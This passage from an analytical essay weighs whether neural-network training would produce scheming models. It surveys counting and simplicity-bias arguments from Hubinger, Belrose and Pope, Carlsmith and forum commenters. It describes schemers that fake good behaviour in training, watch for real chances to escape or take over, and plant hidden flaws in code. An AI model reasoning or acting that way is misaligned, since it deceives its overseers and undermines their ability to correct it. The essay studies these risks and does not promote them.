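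Hubinger says the mistake is to claim that there is only one way to implement the line. Adding comments or other inactive code to the shortest program for the line gives a different program that computes the same line. Suppose, with invented figures, that all programs are 1,000 bits long, the rule for the line takes 100 bits and a table of the memorised points takes 600. The line leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 programs compute it. The table leaves only 400 bits free, which must also specify what the program does everywhere else, so there are 2^400 memorising programs in total. A program drawn at random from those that fit the points is therefore 2^500 times more likely to compute the line than to memorise.

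So counting programs predicts that learners will do well on new inputs, and counting parameter settings predicts much the same for networks. The parody gives no reason to reject that kind of counting argument. But Belrose and Pope did not invent the version they attacked. In his talk, Hubinger asked how many models there are in each class, and when someone asked what he meant by the space of models, he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions.

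Belrose also objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs. Hubinger answered that programs were only a convenient way to expose the mistake, and that he would happily count parameter settings instead, but nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose thinks this answer concedes the point. If "more" means more volume in parameter space, then the claim that there are more schemers than aligned models is empirical and could easily be false. The argument then loses its appeal, which was that one could see it was true without measuring anything.

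The parody shows that one can't ignore how probable each possibility is, but it would be just as much of a mistake to ignore how many there are of each kind. The tanh network with large starting weights tended to learn complicated functions because there were so many of them, although each simple one was far more probable.

### Whether good generalisation counts against schemers

Belrose and Pope go further and write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, the laws of ballistics are strongly biased towards projectiles hitting what people aim at. People hit their targets because they learned to predict where projectiles land and aimed accordingly. Similarly, when a model generalises badly, engineers guess what was missing from the training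 data, add it and try again. The commenter's point was that a record of such successes is not a rebuttal to specific reasons for expecting trouble in a new situation.

Belrose answered that the match between networks and human wishes isn't a coincidence, because people design architectures to work well, brains resemble artificial networks in some ways, and people and models learn from the same world. But designers judge architectures mainly by their performance on tests, and a schemer would perform well on those. Belrose doubted that a schemer could perform well on such tests, or at least that a model that does is likely to be a schemer. That doubt is reasonable, but the success of deep learning on ordinary tasks doesn't show whether it is correct.

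Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a later comment on the essay that for a capable enough schemer, giving the right answers in training is the best way to pursue almost any goal. The schemer works out those answers using the same skills as an aligned model, so it doesn't have to store them as special cases, as a memorising network does. It can do this just as well for problems it has never seen.

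The difference matters for another of Belrose and Pope's parodies, this one of the argument that schemers are likely because their goals can be simple. They point out that an overfitting network could also be very simple outside its training set, where it might always output the same number, yet networks don't overfit. But such a network would not be simple overall. For the addition task, it would have to store 992 pairs of numbers and their sums, which takes about 5 kilobytes as a plain list, while a program that adds needs only a few bytes. A preference for simplicity therefore explains why networks don't memorise. A schemer has no such table, so the same preference would have to count against it for some other reason.

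### Outputs that change little

The more important of Belrose and Pope's other reasons is that networks are biased towards learning *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. A schemer has to behave well while it might be in a test, then change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it is not in one and could get away with misbehaving. Writers on AI safety call this change a *treacherous turn*. If functions that change sharply in response to small differences are hard for networks to learn, a schemer's behaviour should be hard to learn too.

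Networks do favour low-frequency functions. The seven-input network never learned parity, the extreme case of a high-frequency function, and the untrained image classifiers showed a similar preference. Belrose has defended the argument by saying that the research on frequency is rigorous and concerns how networks actually work, unlike theories about idealised computers.

A schemer also can't easily avoid the sharp change by behaving worse gradually, which makes the argument stronger than it might look. If its behaviour worsened gradually as the evidence of a real opportunity grew stronger, it would misbehave a little in the more realistic tests, and training would penalise that. The change therefore has to be steeper when the tests are closer to real opportunities.

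It is much less clear that a treacherous turn is a high-frequency function in the relevant sense. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, presents the argument as an example of what we could conclude if we knew the inductive biases of AI models. It says that if we can determine that a behaviour is high-frequency, we can have some confidence that networks will not learn it by default. In the comments, a reader asked what high and low frequency mean for anything more abstract than a curve. The reply was that this is unclear, and that it isn't obvious how to tell whether a high-level concept such as deception is high-frequency. The same commenter thought it was about equally vague to claim that goal-directed behaviour has a short description.

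The argument depends heavily on where one measures the change. Replacing "French" with "German" in the instruction "Translate this letter into French" changes one word of the input but nearly every word of the correct output, and language models handle this easily. An aligned model also has to respond sharply to small cues, such as a single word that reveals the user plans to hurt someone. If a bias against sharp responses to small changes in raw text were strong enough to rule out scheming, it would seem to rule out a lot of ordinary competence as well.

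Networks can do these things because their later layers work on features that earlier layers compute from the text, and two texts that differ by one word can have very different features. Suppose a model has learned a feature that is −1 when the situation looks like a test and +1 when it looks like a real opportunity. The texts describing the two situations might be nearly identical, but the feature values are as far apart as they can be, so a rule that behaves well at −1 and badly at +1 doesn't have to be steep as a function of the feature.

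A model might learn such a feature for reasons unrelated to scheming, because telling exercises from real events helps it predict text or do its job. The low-frequency results don't show whether a large model would learn the feature, or whether the feature would separate tests from real opportunities cleanly enough for a gentle rule to work. Those results mostly concern small or untrained networks, where the inputs are the only features available or the hidden features are random.

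So the argument is strongest for a model whose tests closely resemble real opportunities and which has no feature that distinguishes them. But such a model would have trouble scheming whatever its inductive bias, because it couldn't identify when to stop behaving well.

### Chains of reasoning in shallow networks

Belrose and Pope's other reason is that modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. In most of them, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on, so information can skip any layer. With three layers there are eight possible routes from input to output. Only one goes through all three, and the average route goes through one and a half. If most of the computation happens along the shorter routes, it will be hard for a network to carry out a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. Scheming seems to need such a sequence,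 because the model has to infer that it is in training, then that bad behaviour would lead the trainers to change it, and then that it should behave well for now.

That sequence isn't very long, but a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can get around the limit. It reads each step back as input, so it gets a fresh pass through all its layers for the next one. The limit then applies to what the model can work out between one written word and the next. This could still be good news, since a schemer would have to do some of its scheming in text that people can read, but it isn't a reason to expect no scheming.

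Byrnes gives a more general reply. He accepts that deception demands more than honesty because it requires long-term planning, and that a network with random parameters certainly can't do it. But the dispute is about powerful AI systems, which are assumed to be able to plan and deceive effectively already. Training must have overcome any bias against those abilities, so that bias is no reason to think the systems lack them. A schemer would still need extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Byrnes counts this as real evidence against scheming, though he thinks it might be extremely weak.

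I don't think this fully refutes the argument. A system that can plan over long periods need not do so every time it answers a question, and a bias against long chains of reasoning could affect how often it does. But this is a weaker claim than Belrose and Pope need.

### The estimate of 0.1%

Belrose and Pope describe their points about inductive bias as very brief and promise a fuller treatment in a later post. They add that the parts of the brain most like a trained network don't scheme, and that the language areas, for example, don't pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden objective. But whole people do scheme, and one commenter on the essay observed that job-seekers, politicians and people taking tests often misrepresent their motives when others are selecting among them. The commenter thought this was reason enough to take the scheming hypothesis seriously without any counting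 argument. Carlsmith welcomed the essay but also said it had not covered all the main arguments for expecting schemers.

Refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to the probability we would have given scheming without that argument. Someone who began by thinking a schemer and an aligned model equally likely would need evidence favouring the aligned model by about a thousand to one to reach a 0.1% probability of scheming. Belrose and Pope might instead begin with a much lower probability, on the grounds that scheming is a very specific hypothesis and that, in their view, goals are only patterns in behaviour. But then their conclusion would rest mostly on that starting point, because neither the low-frequency argument nor the argument about shallow networks includes an estimate of how strongly it favours aligned models.

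## The case that simplicity bias makes scheming likely

Hubinger's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Belrose and Pope's. In the discussion under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he put the chance of schemers at about 80% if the first AI able to transform society comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it achieves. He put it at about 30% if that AI comes from GPT-style training on text. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously, but the gap between them fits his argument that schemers become more likely as the intended goal gets more complicated.

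### Three models that pass the same training

Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that only a model that fully understands what its trainers want can do well. He then compares three such models, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell.

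The Pascal model is the schemer, and the Jesus and Luther models are two kinds of aligned model. The Jesus model has the intended goal written into it. The Luther model has a *pointer*, a goal that refers to the trainers' wishes without specifying them.

Hubinger's sum for a model's complexity, with "optimiser" standing for its procedure for choosing actions, is

K(model) = K(world model) + K(optimiser) + K(goal).

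All three models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so in Hubinger's account they differ only in the last term. The Jesus model needs a full description of the training objective. The Luther model needs a description of where to look for it, which is hard to get right. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, and so makes a mistake if it sees a person first. Likewise, "what this person says" and "what the head of the company says" might agree most of the time, but a model that looks to the wrong one loses reward when they differ.

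The Pascal model only needs some long-term goal, such as collecting stamps. It can use its knowledge of the world to work out what the trainers want, and do that for now. A more complicated intended goal therefore makes the first two models more complex but not the third, and at some point the schemer becomes the simplest of the three. Hubinger uses this division into parts as a picture to analyse and does not predict that real models will be built this way.

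### Counting the free bits

Byrnes argues that the simplicity argument and the counting argument are the same argument. The counting version is that "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity version is that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If the specification stops after "is", whatever comes next in memory becomes the goal. As with Hubinger's programs for a straight line, a shorter specification leaves more bits free, and the counting argument is based on the number of ways to set those bits.

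Suppose that eight bits describe a model's goal, so there are 256 possible settings. Three of the bits are enough to say that the goal is a long-term one, while the intended goal requires particular values for seven:

| Specification | Fixed bits | Free bits | Settings | Share of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some long-term goal | 3 | 5 | 32 | 1/8 |
| The intended goal | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1/128 |

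If all settings are equally likely, a schemer is 16 times as probable as an aligned model, because 32 settings produce a schemer and only 2 produce an aligned model. Equivalently, the schemer's specification is four bits shorter, and 2^4 = 16.

Each long-term goal takes up all eight bits, so it has only one setting. The intended goal is therefore simpler than any single schemer's goal and twice as probable, but schemers as a group are still far more probable. Hubinger makes the same point with algebra in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Let a be the number of bits in the simplest aligned goal, l the number needed to make a goal long-term, and b the number needed to pick out one such goal. Schemers are more probable whenever l is less than a, even if l + b is greater than a. In the example, l is 3, b is 5 and a is 7. Hubinger grants that someone could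 dispute whether l is less than a, though he suspects that even l + b is less than a.

The example assumes that all 32 ways of filling in the free bits produce a working schemer. But random bits might not encode a goal, or might encode one that gives the model no reason to behave well in training. If only one of the 32 worked, the aligned model would be twice as probable as the schemer.

Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, also doubted that l is small. A model can't have a long-term goal without some conception of the long term, and some goals it learns may make sense only within a task. For example, "start wrapping up the work to show to the human" is useful only near the end of a task.

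The argument also needs a model that can already plan and deceive. In one experiment Hubinger describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Such an agent can't collect coins now as part of a plan to do something else years later, so an arbitrary long-term goal would make it worse at the game. The bits become free to vary only once a model understands its situation well enough that almost any long-term goal leads it to behave well. Byrnes, who assumes such a model, would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger if there were other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

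### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of the advantage. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters, and a schemer that didn't represent honesty would save at most about one millionth of the model's capacity.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to look honest. It is therefore simpler only by whatever complexity is added by turning a concept the model already has into a goal. Kirk had made a similar objection the year before. If the schemer's world model contains a full description of the training objective, and something that refers to it, an aligned model can use the same reference as its goal.

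Hubinger answered that a very strong preference for simplicity would shrink the world model too, perhaps to little more than a model of physics. The model would work out everything else while running, and would have no stored concept of honesty to point to. That might be true of the shortest possible program, but it doesn't sound much like a large language model, which plausibly stores very many human concepts in its parameters.

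Pointing to a concept the model has already stored could add very little complexity. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi is probably harder to learn, but someone who understands both can pursue either, and it isn't obvious that "go for that" is longer when "that" is wabi-sabi than when it is pleasure. Still, some concepts might be easier to point to than others, and schemers have more goals to choose from.

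To limit the size of this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each one its own address, so the average address need not be longer than that. If the intended goal has an average address and each bit takes one parameter, pointing to it takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest schemer's goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

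The same reasoning challenges Hubinger's relative optimism about language models trained only to predict text, which he bases on prediction being a simple goal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the relevant measure is a goal's simplicity given the model's knowledge of the world, and that something close to reward could be just as simple as prediction. Taken naively, Hubinger's argument also implies that scheming would be much less likely if the training text came from a simple rule, such as every page linked from a Reddit post with more than three upvotes, than if a company had assembled it less systematically. Greenblatt finds this very implausible.

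Whether a 50-bit difference is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If simple goals help because they leave parameters free for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion will make no noticeable difference. But if the prior is 2^(−K), where K is a model's description length in bits, each extra bit halves the model's probability. The parts that the two models share reduce both probabilities by the same factor, so the models' size doesn't affect the ratio between them. The 50-bit difference then makes the schemer 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable as the other model.

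Hubinger describes alignment researchers as some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a disadvantage of ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

However, the figure of 50 bits assumes that all 2^50 concepts have addresses of the same length, which under this prior makes them equally probable goals. The factor of 10^15 therefore restates the strict counting argument and isn't independent evidence for it. If the network gave shorter addresses to concepts that matter in training, the intended goal's disadvantage could be much smaller. With a ten-bit address, it would be at most a factor of about a thousand.

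### From bits to volume

The argument works only if each extra bit in a goal's description roughly halves the volume of parameter space that produces that goal. In a real network, the counterpart of a free bit, one that can take either value, is a direction in which the parameters can move without worsening training performance. A schemer could plausibly have many such directions, because it performs equally well whether it wants stamps or paperclips. An aligned model's goal can change less before performance suffers. So it makes sense to restate the argument in terms of volume, but nobody has derived the volumes for a real network.

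The rate could be very different from one halving per bit. Suppose, for illustration, that a pointer depends on 50 parameters. If each only needs the right sign, a random draw gets them all right with probability 2^(−50), as the argument requires. If each has to fall within a particular hundredth of its range, the probability is 10^(−100). If the network could store the pointer in a million different places, the probability would be up to a million times higher. None of these factors depends on the length of the goal's description.

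Existing theory doesn't supply the rate. Classical work on description length assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out is false for neural networks. Singular learning theory doesn't need that assumption and uses its own measure, the learning coefficient, which is a kind of effective parameter count. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats the learning coefficient and description length as separate notions of simplicity.

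Carlsmith's rate of one parameter per bit is also only a convenience. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the relationship between parameter count and effective complexity as unclear during fine-tuning on a new task. More generally, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) finds a conceptual gap between the theory of program length and the description lengths researchers can use in practice for networks.

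Scherlis and Belrose give one exact conversion between volume and description length. They treat the whole neighbourhood around a trained network as the model and encode it using the starting distribution of the parameters. If that distribution is uniform, halving the neighbourhood's volume adds exactly one bit to the model's description. But under this definition a model is simple because its neighbourhood is large, so we would have to measure the volumes to say whether a schemer is simpler.

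Carlsmith has a similar worry about the Levin bound. Whatever the distribution, one can choose a code that gives short descriptions to the probable regions of parameter space, so the bound might seem to show only that probable things are probable. He finds the experiments more informative because they measure simplicity independently, using Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The experiments don't provide the missing rate either, because they ranked functions, while Hubinger compares the lengths of goals inside a program. The seven-input networks had no goals in this sense, so their results would have been the same whether the description of a schemer's goal was short or long.

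Belrose says he may agree that the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, could lead to scheming if we really assume it. He regards this as a reason not to use the prior as a model of deep learning. That seems a fair response to the argument as it stands, since the argument's most important number comes from an assumption about programs, not from anything known about networks.

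### What scheming costs

The extra reasoning that scheming requires is also a disadvantage. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking for a real opportunity to escape or take over when some apparent opportunities may be traps. Carlsmith adds that it may try to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws in code, and then it has to avoid getting caught. Such sabotage is demanding but optional. A spy on the Manhattan Project could act exactly like a loyal employee unless they also sabotaged the work.

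Carlsmith roughly compares the extra reasoning a scheming model needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to decide to play along, it uses about 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on getting reward. Carlsmith's generous estimate of the saving from a simpler goal is one millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, and Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably matters more.

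The comparison is shaky, as he admits. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of reaching it again each time. Both effects could also be too small to matter compared with ordinary differences between training runs, such as when the developers stop training.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but denies that they are more complex. The extra work happens in the *activations*, the temporary numbers that a model computes while running, so it needn't take up any parameters. He also doubts that developers could use a preference for speed to prevent scheming. In an experiment with translation models, those just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Hubinger takes this as evidence that selecting for the least computation harms performance. But the result only suggests that speed is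 a bad main criterion. Some pressure towards speed could still count against schemers if their advantage in simplicity is small.

Carlsmith doubts that a schemer and an aligned model would differ only in their goals. This doubt damages Hubinger's argument more than the loss of speed does, because the schemer's extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. If every bit halves a model's probability, bits needed for scheming count as much as bits saved on the goal. For example, if the schemer saves 50 bits on its goal but its routine for spotting real opportunities takes 60 bits that the aligned model doesn't need, the aligned model would be about a thousand times as probable as the schemer.

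A sufficiently general planner might need no special routine for deciding when to misbehave, since it could work that out the same way it works out everything else. But for the goal to determine which of the two models is simpler, the rest of the models would have to match in complexity to within a few dozen bits out of something like a trillion. A three-part sketch of a model seems unlikely to justify that much precision.

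### Strange goals

If training selects strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, we should expect schemers to have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever they trained on. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that trains only on collecting gold coins but ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because that is the simplest goal. He is sceptical of such predictions, and notes that schemers in stories usually have goals closer to their training, such as getting gold for ever. Byrnes's version doesn't require the model to learn the simplest goal, but it has the same problem, because a goal made of leftover bits need not be connected to training either.

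One could reply that training makes frequently used concepts easier to point to, so a schemer trained on gold coins would probably have a goal related to gold. That would make the schemer's goal less strange, but it should also reduce the goal's simplicity advantage, because the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent in training and should become easier to point to as well.

A strong preference for simple goals could also remove a model's reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well partly so that training won't change its goal. If SGD keeps simplifying goals after the scheming starts, a model whose goal is not the simplest possible will lose that goal however well it behaves. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answers that the model would reason that the inductive bias might favour it, and that it should perform well in case it does. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think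 it might be favoured if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

Hubinger has a second argument, for the case where the path of training does matter, which doesn't require the schemer to have a strange goal. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals that go along with reward, such as a liking for gold coins. Later it learns how its training works, and by then it understands what the trainers want more accurately than its goals match it. SGD could correct those goals little by little, or it could make them long-term. Hubinger argues that the second change is small and improves performance immediately, because a model that wants gold coins forever will see that it should do whatever the trainers want for now. But this argument depends on which change to a half-trained model improves its performance fastest, and we can't learn that by drawing parameters at random.

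## The case that these results support neither side

Someone can accept every measurement on small networks and still reject both arguments. When Belrose and Pope appeal to a bias towards simplicity, they mainly mean that a network's outputs change little when its inputs change. Hubinger means that a short program could do the same job as the network. Nobody has measured how simple a schemer or an aligned model is in either sense, and the kind of simplicity networks favour may not quite match either one.

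No single source sets out this third position in full, so this section reconstructs it by applying points from existing debates to both optimists and pessimists. Critics of the small-network work have objected to its measures of complexity, but they were discussing why networks perform well on new data, not scheming. In the dispute over counting arguments, people on both sides have said it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from a network's prior.

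### Inputs with no distances between them

In 2020 Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind the perceptron proof, posted a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The commenter nostalgebraist objected to measuring complexity on finite sets of inputs. The researchers compare a network with a baseline in which all 2^128 functions are equally likely, which treats the 128 inputs as unrelated. Real inputs are usually related, since some are more alike than others. Two photographs can be nearly identical, but hardly any of the possible functions give similar inputs similar outputs. A learner that treats similar inputs even loosely alike will therefore look extremely biased by comparison. If the complexity measure also gives such functions low scores, the learner will seem to prefer simplicity.

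Even a perceptron favors some simple functions. All seven of its weights are positive in one draw out of 128, and it then outputs 1 for every input except the one that is all zeros. If a coin flip decided each output separately, those outputs would come up once in 2^128 attempts. The perceptron produces them more often because each weight pushes 64 of the inputs in the same direction. In nostalgebraist's view, this follows from presenting the inputs as lists of numbers and isn't special to neural networks. Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on how the inputs are presented. The researchers list them in binary order, so a string of outputs compresses well roughly when some of the input bits predict the output, and the network receives those same bits.

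Skalse replied that discrete measures were only a proxy, though an informative one, and that anyone who estimates probabilities by sampling has to sort functions into a finite number of kinds. He agreed with nostalgebraist's point about the inputs but didn't see how it counted against his conclusions. That seems a fair answer about performance on new data, where a tendency to treat similar inputs alike is useful whatever one calls it. The objection matters more for scheming. If this tendency is most of what the experiments found, the important question is whether a network treats a test and a real opportunity to scheme as similar, which a table of 128 outputs can't show.

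A referee for the journal version of the tanh experiments was much harsher, calling the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and proposing a title that claimed far less. Mingard and colleagues replied that bigger networks gave much the same results. They also compared their set-up to the Ising model, which is a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, though physicists have learned a lot from it about real ones. The comparison suits the question they were asking, because a seven-input network can easily overfit and yet usually doesn't, which is the puzzle they wanted to explain. But such a network has nothing that corresponds to recognising a test.

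### Short programs and smooth functions

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment under Skalse's post that the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to smoothness than to short programs. A preference for smooth functions mainly helps a network fill in values between the examples it has seen, and may not help with other kinds of prediction. He argued more generally that a measure simple enough to compute detects only some ways of compressing things. For example, a file that shrinks when zipped has a short description, but many files with short descriptions don't shrink.

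Skalse thought program length was still relevant, but he agreed that some functions with short programs are hard for networks. One of his examples is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A standard fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones won't reliably copy even ones. Another is recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, which is easy to describe but hard for such a network.

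The single neuron from the start of the report suggests why copying fails. Every odd number ends in 1 in binary, so the last output can fit the training data either by copying the last input or by always giving 1. For the single neuron, "always 1" was three times as probable as copying. "Copy every digit" is one short rule for a person or a programmer, but a fully connected network has a separate set of weights for each output. Nothing makes it apply what it has learned about the other digits to the last one.

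Skalse added that the identity function is also very smooth, meaning that its outputs change gradually with its inputs, so his example is a problem for both sides. The function has about as short a program as a function can have, which is the property Hubinger's argument depends on, while Belrose and Pope's argument depends on smoothness. Yet the network learns a different function when the training data allows one. Skalse expected fully connected networks to favour functions that need few logic gates, or something close to that, but the identity function needs no gates because it only copies its input.

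In *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, a discussion of the same research, Mingard agreed that program length is not the best measure. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, calculated where the graph of a random network's output is likely to bend, for networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. The calculation helps explain why such networks may favour simple shapes, and why some functions with short descriptions are hard for them. For example, one sentence can describe a zigzag with a million identical teeth, but its graph has about two million bends, and each hidden neuron can add only one.

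These weaknesses also vary with the design of the network. Language models copy text easily, and Skalse mentioned components that make arithmetic easier for a network to learn. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLUs with learned components that give a network a more complex prior. The resulting networks did better on several kinds of problem, including tabular data, where neural networks have historically struggled. So even a correct account of what is simple for one design might not apply to the model whose goals are in question.

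### Measures that mostly agree

Skalse's main defence was that most complexity measures give roughly similar values for most objects. So if a function's probability falls as its complexity rises under several measures that researchers can compute, the same is probably true under whichever measure is ideal for neural networks.

Nostalgebraist answered that this may hold while the objects stay the same, but not when researchers translate them into another mathematical setting, such as by turning a function on real numbers into a table. Suppose someone cuts a bell curve into a trillion vertical strips and scatters them along the number line. The original and the scattered version are equally compressible if distances don't matter, but the original is far simpler if an approximate description is enough. Confusing two neighbouring strips causes almost no error before the scattering, but may cause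 an error of a hundred million units afterwards.

Skalse's defence assumes what Carlsmith calls *simplicity realism*, the view that simplicity is something objective which all the different measures track imperfectly. Carlsmith thinks this view may have merit, since the measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume it. Even program length depends on the programming language. Theorists usually set this aside because switching languages changes any program's length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Carlsmith is unsure when that constant matters.

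The choice of description language could easily matter here, because Carlsmith estimated the schemer's simplicity advantage at no more than about 50 bits. If a translator between two reasonable languages takes 1,000 bits, the schemer could be simpler in one language and the aligned model in the other. Agreement between simplicity measures is good evidence when the functions differ enormously, as a constant function and a random-looking one do. But an aligned model and a schemer would share nearly all their knowledge and skills, so measures that agree about almost everything else could still disagree about which of the two is simpler.

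### From simple to probable

Both arguments also depend on simple things having large volumes, but the experiments mainly support the converse, that things with large volumes are simple. A commenter in *parsing chris mingard on neural networks* stressed this difference because readers who know the Solomonoff prior, which guarantees every short program a high probability, may assume that networks work the same way. Mingard agreed that the evidence supports only the inference from large volume to simplicity. He gave the identity function as an example of a simple function with a small volume, though he expects such exceptions to be rare.

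This helps the optimists only if the aligned model's function has a larger volume than a schemer's. If large volumes always belong to simple functions, complicated functions must have small volumes, and a schemer's function may well be complicated. But the aligned model's volume could be even smaller. Suppose an aligned model's function has a complexity of 100 bits and a schemer's has 150, and the Levin bound holds with its constants at a = 1 and b = 0. The aligned model's probability is then at most 2^(−100) and the schemer's at most 2^(−150). If the aligned model's function is one of the exceptions, its probability might be 2^(−200), and the schemer could be more probable by a factor of up to 2^50.

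Hubinger's argument has the same gap in reverse, since a shorter description raises only the upper bound on a schemer's probability. Mingard expects exceptions to be rare, which would help if the two models were typical of their complexity, but there's no obvious way to check that. Skalse also acknowledged that the reasoning behind the Levin bound applies equally to every network architecture, although architectures clearly differ in their biases. We therefore can't use the bound to predict the biases of any particular architecture.

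### A counting argument from a real prior

One could try to avoid all these proxies by starting from the prior of an actual network. In the 2024 dispute over counting arguments, Hubinger granted that the Solomonoff prior is wrong about networks in many ways, and proposed replacing it with whichever prior is closest to deep learning while still allowing theoretical reasoning. Belrose answered that such a prior exists, namely the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues had used as a stand-in for randomly drawn networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea as "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but added that connecting such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception gets tricky. Belrose had never seen such an argument and told Hubinger to go ahead and make it.

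A toy version, which doesn't come from either of them, shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a very wide network has one output, positive for good behaviour and negative for bad, and that training has shown it a single situation, in which it behaves well. In a random network of this kind, the outputs for two situations follow a joint normal distribution with some correlation ρ. If both outputs average zero, the chance that the network behaves badly in a second situation is arccos(ρ)/π:

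| Correlation between the two situations | Chance of bad behaviour in the second |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

The result depends on the correlation. If it reflects the raw text of a test and a real opportunity, which might be nearly identical, bad behaviour is unlikely, much as Belrose and Pope argue. If it reflects features that separate the two situations, bad behaviour is much more likely. We can't tell from the mathematics which applies to a large model. The calculation also covers every kind of bad behaviour, including plain malfunction, so even an exact answer wouldn't be the probability of scheming.

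A Gaussian process also can't learn new features. In *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, a commenter argued that an ordinary trained network may develop a single neuron that detects cars, while a Gaussian process would have to approximate cars by combining a huge number of existing features and would probably generalise worse. Mingard replied that learning features saves parameters but isn't what makes networks generalise well. He suggested assuming, until someone showed otherwise, that training also resembles random sampling at larger scales. His later thesis concluded that the resemblance fails when networks learn features.

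Neither side has made the calculation that would connect these experiments to scheming. Carlsmith hadn't investigated the results on random parameters in depth, and he doesn't use them in his estimates of a schemer's advantage.

### Choosing what to count

The 2026 post that compared AI goals with Bertrand's random chords makes a more general objection. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is picked. Picking its midpoint evenly along a radius gives 1/2, while picking it evenly over the circle's area gives 1/4, because the midpoints of the longer chords cover half of any radius but only a quarter of the area. According to the post, people who count goals have usually made a similar choice without noticing.

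In a comment on *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, drocta considered a neuron with two inputs, whose two weights and bias term are drawn uniformly from a cube. The neuron can compute 14 functions, so counting them equally gives each a probability of 1/14. Weighting each function by the volume of the cube that produces it instead gives 13/48 to "always 1", 2/48 to "or" and 1/48 to "and".

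Swapping every 0 with a 1 turns "and" into "or", so one would expect the two functions to be equally simple, yet "or" is twice as probable. If the inputs were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the two functions would be equally probable. So even in a network with three parameters, the choice of input encoding can change which function is more probable.

A commenter on the 2026 post replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost no way of choosing a space of minds gives a large share to minds that value human happiness. The commenter imagined putting random bits in the slot that specifies what AIXI, an idealised agent, values. The chance that the agent would want any particular strange thing would be at most one in a million. A later version of the argument used an enormous network modelled on GPT-2, an early language model. Some fraction of its possible weight settings would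 be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

The author called the first reply a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections. There is probably no privileged way to encode what an agent values, and AIXI is only one framework among many. The author found the enormous network a more reasonable starting point, but still objected that we can infer little from the share of friendly minds in a space until we specify how training selects from it. The author also objected that nobody knows how hard it is to build a process that reliably selects friendly minds.

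The commenter conceded much of this with some illustrative numbers. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. If it grew out of a model trained on human text, the chance might rise to about 20%, and further training might bring it to 50%. The commenter said these were the first figures to come to mind, and used them to argue that the count is still informative, though nearly all the work is in understanding training. But on those figures, the count has almost no effect on the final estimate. The count also doesn't show how many of the models that pass their training are schemers, because almost all unfriendly networks drawn at random would fail that training.

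### What to believe if both arguments fail

Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* puts the evidence from the counting argument at "~0". The commenter who defended counting compared the argument to noticing that a mole is spreading. A spreading mole isn't necessarily cancerous, but it is more worrying than one that stays the same, and the 2026 post's author agreed.

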